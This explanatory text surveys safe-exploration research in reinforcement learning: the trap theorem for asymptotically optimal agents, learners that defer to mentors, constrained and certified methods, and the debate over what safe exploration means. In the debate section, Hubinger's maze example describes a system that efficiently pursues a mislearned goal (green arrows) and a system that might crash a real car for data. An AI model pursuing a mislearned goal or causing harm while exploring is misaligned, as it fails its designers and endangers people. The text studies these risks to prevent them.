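Low regret is a demanding standard because it compares the learner with the best it could have done from the start. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even a much weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, leads to disaster. Let V(h) be the learner's expected discounted future reward after a history h, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let V\*(h) be the most that any policy could achieve from that point. A learner is asymptotically optimal (in the strong sense) if V\*(h) − V(h) goes to zero with probability 1 in every computable environment, meaning one whose probabilities a computer could calculate. A learner stuck in a trap can meet this standard, since no policy would do better there.

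The theorem also needs an assumption about the actual environment, called No Heaven, which rules out receiving near-maximal reward forever. Under this assumption, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the learner eventually stops having recognizable opportunities to cause it with even a small fixed probability. If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner is eventually either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced system in the real world could not lose every means of destroying itself without losing many of its other abilities.

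The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an asymptotically optimal learner tries some risky course of action n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance. Another computable environment behaves identically until the next attempt, which brings maximal reward forever. The learner's experience is the same in both environments, so it would never make that attempt and would miss the reward, which contradicts asymptotic optimality. The learner must therefore keep trying every course of action that it keeps getting the chance to try. If each attempt at something dangerous destroys it with probability at least p, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.01, that is under 1% after 500 attempts. However, the theorem sets no time limit, so the disaster could be very far off.

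One researcher recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

Few designers need a learner that succeeds in every computable environment. In some of these environments, the laws of physics change tomorrow, and a learner that rules them out has much less reason to keep jumping. Cohen replies that a learner with more realistic uncertainty must still either give up knowledge or risk destruction. The example of the prize and the trap supports this reply, since it involves only two environments and neither is exotic. But the objection limits what the theorem proves, because a learner in a narrower class of environments may be able to predict which actions are dangerous, as with the tiger.

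A Bayesian learner can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up on rewards it considers unlikely. In an example from the same paper, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 forever with probability ½, and otherwise gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the first step raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, the chance that the action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and the learner never tries it again. Cohen and colleagues consider this kind of behavior reasonable, but whether it is safe depends on the prior.

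### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Their own solution is to let someone else do the exploring. Their learner, Mentee, can defer to a mentor, a trusted person or policy that chooses the action on its behalf. Mentee keeps a probability distribution over possible environments and over the policies the mentor might be following. When it exploits, it maximizes expected reward under these beliefs, and when it explores, it defers. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor, the more likely it is to defer. It measures learning by the information gain

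IG = Σ w′ ln(w′/w),

where w and w′ are the probabilities of each combination of environment and mentor policy before and after the mentor's actions, and the sum runs over all combinations.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero, because a learner that starts with finite uncertainty has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that Mentee's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. The proofs require that Mentee's prior include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that rewards in the far future count for little. Even under these assumptions, Mentee's exploration is safe only if the mentor is safe, and Mentee can still enter a trap while exploiting if it wrongly believes that an action is good.

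One experiment tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 on every step after the agent entered it. Reward dispensers, at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal learners, including one based on Thompson sampling. Those three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on only 6.7% of steps. The comparison favors Mentee, since the other learners had no mentor to help them avoid traps, but the result shows that a mentor can be useful without being good at the task.

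### What counts as safe exploration

Researchers also disagree about what "safe exploration" should mean. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for measuring how well learners respect safety constraints during training. OpenAI's example of the goal is a driverless car that learns to prevent crashes without ever having one. In discussions after Safety Gym's release, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah reported that the field uses "safe exploration" to mean that a learner makes no mistakes, even by accident. Epsilon-greedy is unsafe by this definition because it can fall into traps.

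Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, objected that "accident" has no clear meaning in this definition. It could mean any failure the engineer did not intend, which would cover most of AI safety. It could also mean the system's failure to achieve its own goals, but preventing that only requires making the system more capable. Shah agreed that the definition makes little sense for powerful systems but defended it for current ones, where engineers can use their own knowledge to prevent collisions during training.

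Hubinger proposed defining safe exploration as improving exploration across training episodes. Within an episode, a policy learns to explore because exploring earns reward. For example, OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, learned to check a monster's health, which varied from game to game. Exploration across episodes can sacrifice reward now for better performance later, so designers have to add it deliberately, with random actions or an entropy bonus. A system exploring this way could crash a real car to get data about crashes.

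Hubinger also warned that when a system learns how to explore, its exploration serves the goal it has already learned. Suppose designers want a system to reach the end of a maze, but in training a green arrow always marks the end, and the system learns to look for green arrows. In a larger maze with the arrow somewhere else, it would search efficiently for the arrow. It would have no reason to try the end of the maze too and find out which one the designers wanted, so better exploration would make it more capable without correcting its goal.

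Shah answered that a system uncertain about its goal would also explore to learn more about that goal, because the information would be valuable. In his view, exploration needs damping only if the learner misjudges the value of information. Judging that value correctly takes more than accurate probabilities. In the example of the prize and the trap, a learner with perfectly accurate probabilities still accepts a 40% chance of ruin if its reward understates how bad ruin is. Hubinger replied to Shah that giving a system the right uncertainty could be quite difficult.

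Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, expected the boundaries between episodes to fade, since people learn without them. The two kinds of exploration would then merge, and learners would lose the resets that make many of their mistakes recoverable. Ray also expected the distinction between accidents and other unwanted behavior to become less clear. A robot arm crashing into a table is clearly an accident, but designers also want the arm to avoid movements that wear it out faster. Shah replied that one distinction would remain without episodes, because the training process would still reward some exploration and not the rest.

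## Methods of safe exploration and what each must know in advance

An agent cannot use trial and error to learn which actions are fatal, so every method of safe exploration needs some knowledge in advance. Amodei and colleagues list six methods: using a risk-sensitive criterion that gives rare disasters more weight than average reward does, learning from demonstrations, exploring in simulation, exploring only within bounds known to be safe, allowing only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, and checking risky actions with a human.

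### Limits on expected cost

Designers who put harm into the reward have to decide how many points a crash is worth. A constrained Markov decision process avoids this by keeping a separate account for harm. Each action brings a cost c as well as a reward r, and the learner looks for the policy that

maximizes E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d,

where γ is the discount factor and d is the budget for harm. No amount of reward can justify going over the budget.

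However, the budget limits only the average cost. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, then without discounting, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred is within a budget of d = 0.01.

A learner can also exceed the limit while learning to stay within it. One common method maximizes reward minus λ times cost, raising λ when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. If λ starts too low, it rises only after the learner has exceeded the limit. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained problems are safe only once learning has converged. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, make the same criticism of penalties and of safety critics, which need examples of unsafe outcomes to estimate how risky each action is. These methods learn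 to avoid unsafe outcomes by experiencing them, as Sarsa does in the cliff example.

Lim and colleagues propose learning only from a policy that already stays within a safe set, such as a hand-written controller. This policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it must vary its actions enough for the learner to compare them. The policy can also imitate recorded safe behavior, but it may still stray from the recordings. In that case, Lim and colleagues train on the recordings alone, without new exploration.

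Some algorithms respect an initially unknown limit throughout learning. Plaut and colleagues name two, from 2021 and 2024, and identify three assumptions behind them. The learner starts with a policy that is safe by some margin, the environment resets periodically, and the learner observes the costs. The learner can follow the safe policy before it has learned anything, and the margin lets it try small departures from that policy. Resets return it to a starting point from which the safe policy is known to work. By observing the costs, it can track how much of the budget is left.

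Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use the safe policy as a fallback. Before each action a in state s, their learner checks whether

(discounted cost so far) + γᵗ · Q(s, a) < d,

where Q(s, a) is a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the learner takes action a and then follows the fallback policy. If the check fails, the fallback policy acts instead. With a budget of 10 and 6 already spent, the learner may take an action with an estimated further cost of 3 but not one with 5, again ignoring discounting. The estimate comes from a learned model of the environment, with a surcharge wherever the model is uncertain. More data reduces the surcharge, so the learner can go further before the fallback takes over.

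A test of this method used a real remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. Its fallback policy came from a physics simulator, and training then continued on the real car in five runs with different random seeds. By the end, the car earned about twice the fallback policy's reward, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout learning. The average cost also stayed within the limit when the fallback policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving instead.

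The car experiment is good evidence that the method works on a fast physical system, but it is weaker than the theorem behind the method. The theorem assumes that the car's true behavior always lies within the model's error bars. In the experiment, the error bars came from disagreement among several neural networks, and nothing guarantees that these bars are wide enough.

Vignola and colleagues instead have the learner draw many possible models of the environment and accept only policies that stay within a slightly tightened limit in every model. If a randomly drawn model has probability p of being close enough to the truth, the learner needs ln δ / ln(1 − p) models to include at least one that close with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, that is 299 models for p = 0.01 and about 3 million for p = 0.000001. The bound they prove for p shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables,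 so the guarantee can require an enormous number of models. They report that far fewer are enough in practice.

Their race-car test used a set of neural networks instead of the models in the theorem. It ran with three seeds and described the car's situation with 45 numbers. The learner started from recorded real-world driving, improved on its initial policy and stayed safe. A version that applied the limit only to the average of the networks' cost estimates had higher costs during training, which suggests that the added caution helped keep costs down.

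The fallback policy can be very simple. In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal and compared a fallback policy trained on the original goal with a hand-written rule that brakes. Both kept the learner within the limit, but learning was slower with the braking rule. Stopping isn't always safe, however. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that suddenly stops what it is doing while carrying a heavy box.

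### Certified safe sets

A limit on average cost is not strict enough for kinds of harm where even one violation is too many. An alternative is to let the learner enter only states it has certified as safe. Amodei and colleagues describe a quadcopter that may try anything while it is high above the ground, because there is time for a person or another policy to rescue it. Certification starts from a small region like this and extends it step by step.

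The method needs a safety score for each state, a threshold h below which a state is unsafe, and a number L that limits how fast the score can change with distance. The learner starts in states known to be safe and measures the score as it goes. It certifies a new state s if some certified state s′ satisfies

(lower estimate of the score at s′) − L · (distance from s′ to s) ≥ h.

Suppose a rover's lower estimate of the score at its current position is 1.0, the threshold is 0 and L is 2 per meter. At a distance of x meters, the score cannot be below 1.0 − 2x, so the rover can certify everything within half a meter. If it drives 0.4 meters and gets a lower estimate of 0.6 there, it can certify up to 0.3 meters beyond that point.

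The distance the rover certifies as safe depends on L. If the designers set L to 1 when its true value is 2, the rover certifies a full meter, but the outer half may be unsafe. If they set it to 20 to be careful, the rover certifies only five centimeters at a time.

A safe state is also useless if the learner can't leave it safely, so the learner adds a state only if it can get there from the certified set and back without leaving certified states. The method thus ensures that the learner can recover from the states it adds, instead of assuming that it can recover from every state in the environment. To check for a way back, the learner must know where each action leads, so in the version described here only the scores and rewards are unknown.

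Earlier methods estimate the scores with Gaussian processes, statistical models whose computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces them with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The learner keeps running totals for each cell of a grid, so the computation needed to add a measurement doesn't grow with the amount of data.

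In September 2026, they reported a simulated test on a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, based on orbital images. Slopes steeper than 29 degrees counted as unsafe, which ruled out a sixth of the cells. The new method finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computing time without entering an unsafe cell. A Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and entered one. A single violation is weak evidence of which method is safer. The paper also reports 1,979 certified states for the new method and 674 for the Gaussian-process method. The first figure can't be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600.

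The faster method needs more measurements because it expands the safe set more conservatively. It is better suited to problems where computing power is scarce than to those where each measurement means driving a rover to a new place. Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state. They set δ to 0.05, so even if L is right, the guarantee allows up to a 5% chance of a violation at some point.

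Certification also limits what the learner can find. If a safe plain lies beyond a ditch, the learner never reaches it, however valuable it is. Ground that is only just safe can also block the way. In Murali and colleagues' method, the uncertainty in a score never falls below L times the radius over which the learner averages, so such ground may never be certified.

The same thing can happen with policies. Passing a tire on the left and passing it on the right may both be safe, but a gradual change from one route to the other goes through policies that hit the tire. Vignola and colleagues prove that their learner ends up close to the best policy it can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A better policy may exist that the learner has no safe way to reach.

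### Asking for help

A mentor can supply knowledge during learning, as the learner finds out what it needs to know. Besides a mentor, Mentee (described earlier) required a prior that included the true environment. Plaut and colleagues (2024) replace that prior with a measure of how similar two situations are.

At each step, the learner sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner's score is its chance of surviving the whole run, which is the product of its probabilities of avoiding catastrophe at each step. A survival chance of 0.999 per step leaves only a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of surviving 1,000 steps. To survive 1,000 steps with probability 99%, the learner must keep the risk per step to about 1 in 100,000.

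The total risk that the learner adds to the mentor's must therefore go to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. Sublinear regret, the usual target in bandit problems, does not guarantee this. If the total risk grows like √T, the average risk per step goes to zero, but so does the chance of survival, roughly like e^(−√T). The learner can meet the stricter requirement by adjusting its caution to the length of the run.

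The learner never observes the survival probabilities, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe has happened. It learns only from the mentor's choices.

The first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, then in the worst case the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in a long enough run, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other is slightly risky, and the learner can't use what it learns in one section to tell which action is safe in another.

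If a learner has a million steps divided equally into 10,000 sections and can ask 1,000 questions, at least 9,000 sections remain unexplained. It therefore has to guess on about 900,000 steps and gets about half of them wrong. With L = 1 in the proof's construction, a wrong guess carries an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but 450,000 wrong guesses leave a survival chance of about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

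The positive result requires two conditions. First, similar situations must call for similar actions, meaning that using the mentor's action from a situation at distance x lowers the chance of survival by at most L times x. The negative example also satisfies this condition, so the condition isn't sufficient on its own. Second, the mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. "Brake if the car ahead is closer than a certain distance" is a simple class because one number determines the whole policy, while a class that allows any pattern of actions across 10,000 sections is not simple. For some classes, including the braking rule, the proof also requires that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places.

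Under these conditions, the learner can keep a weight for each candidate policy and usually follow one that has agreed with the mentor so far. It occasionally asks for help at random to update the weights. It also asks before taking any action it has never seen the mentor take in a similar situation. The weights limit how many mistakes it makes, and asking before unfamiliar actions limits how bad each mistake can be. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the added risk of catastrophe and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help go to zero as T grows.

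Avoiding catastrophe is only part of a task, since a robot that never moves may be perfectly safe but accomplish nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to reward in Markov decision processes with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states. They compare the learner's reward with that of a mentor who starts from the same state, so if the learner enters a trap on its first step, its loss includes all the reward the mentor goes on to collect. They prove that the learner's total loss and the number of questions it asks both grow more slowly than T.

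The main step is to show that this loss is at most T + 1 times the learner's regret in the catastrophe problem. A "catastrophe" in that problem can be many kinds of event, including entering a region of the environment where reward is poor. The learner never sees the survival probabilities, so its behavior doesn't depend on which event they describe, and the same guarantee covers all of them. A learner that is good enough at avoiding every such event therefore ends up in states about as good as the mentor's.

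The guarantee is still far from practical. Ignoring constant factors, the number of questions and the lost reward can both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, this bound allows about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 534,000 with ten. With ten dimensions, it guarantees that questions fall to a tenth of all steps only after 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The learner must also recognize unfamiliar situations perfectly, which remains an open problem for current systems.

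The mentor's quality also limits the guarantee. According to the 2025 paper, Kosoy proved in 2019 that a learner can eventually surpass a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, but the proof assumes finitely many states and possible environments.

Amodei and colleagues warn that a learner may also explore too often or too fast for human mentors to judge its actions, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. A race car that makes 60 decisions a second has about 17 milliseconds for each, which is too little time to consult a person.

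### Exploring in simulation

In a simulator, the learner can crash as often as necessary because the simulator resets after every crash. Ordinary exploration methods assume that mistakes can be undone in this way. Training robots in simulation was already common in 2016, when Amodei and colleagues suggested learning about dangers there and then exploring more cautiously in the real world. They expected some real-world exploration to always be necessary because no simulator captures a complex situation perfectly.

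The designers must know how wrong the simulator can be. Wendl and colleagues assume a known limit on how much its predictions can differ from reality for every state and action. The fallback policy must then be safe in every world within that limit. Suppose a simulator predicts that a car will stop within 2 meters, with an error of at most half a meter. A policy that always brakes 2.5 meters before an obstacle is safe in all of these worlds. If the real floor is slippery and the car needs 2.8 meters, the policy hits the obstacle despite having passed every test in simulation. Allowing for a larger error makes the policy safer but restricts what it can do, and if the error is large enough, no useful policy meets the safety requirement.

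Measuring the error takes data from the real system, and safe operation provides the least data about the states where accidents happen. A cautious fallback policy can make up for some of this missing data. In one set of simulated tests, Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies without disturbances, then added random errors of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1. The learner still stayed within its limits on all five tasks. They attribute this to fallback policies that were conservative enough, so the margin for error has to be built into the policy before learning starts.
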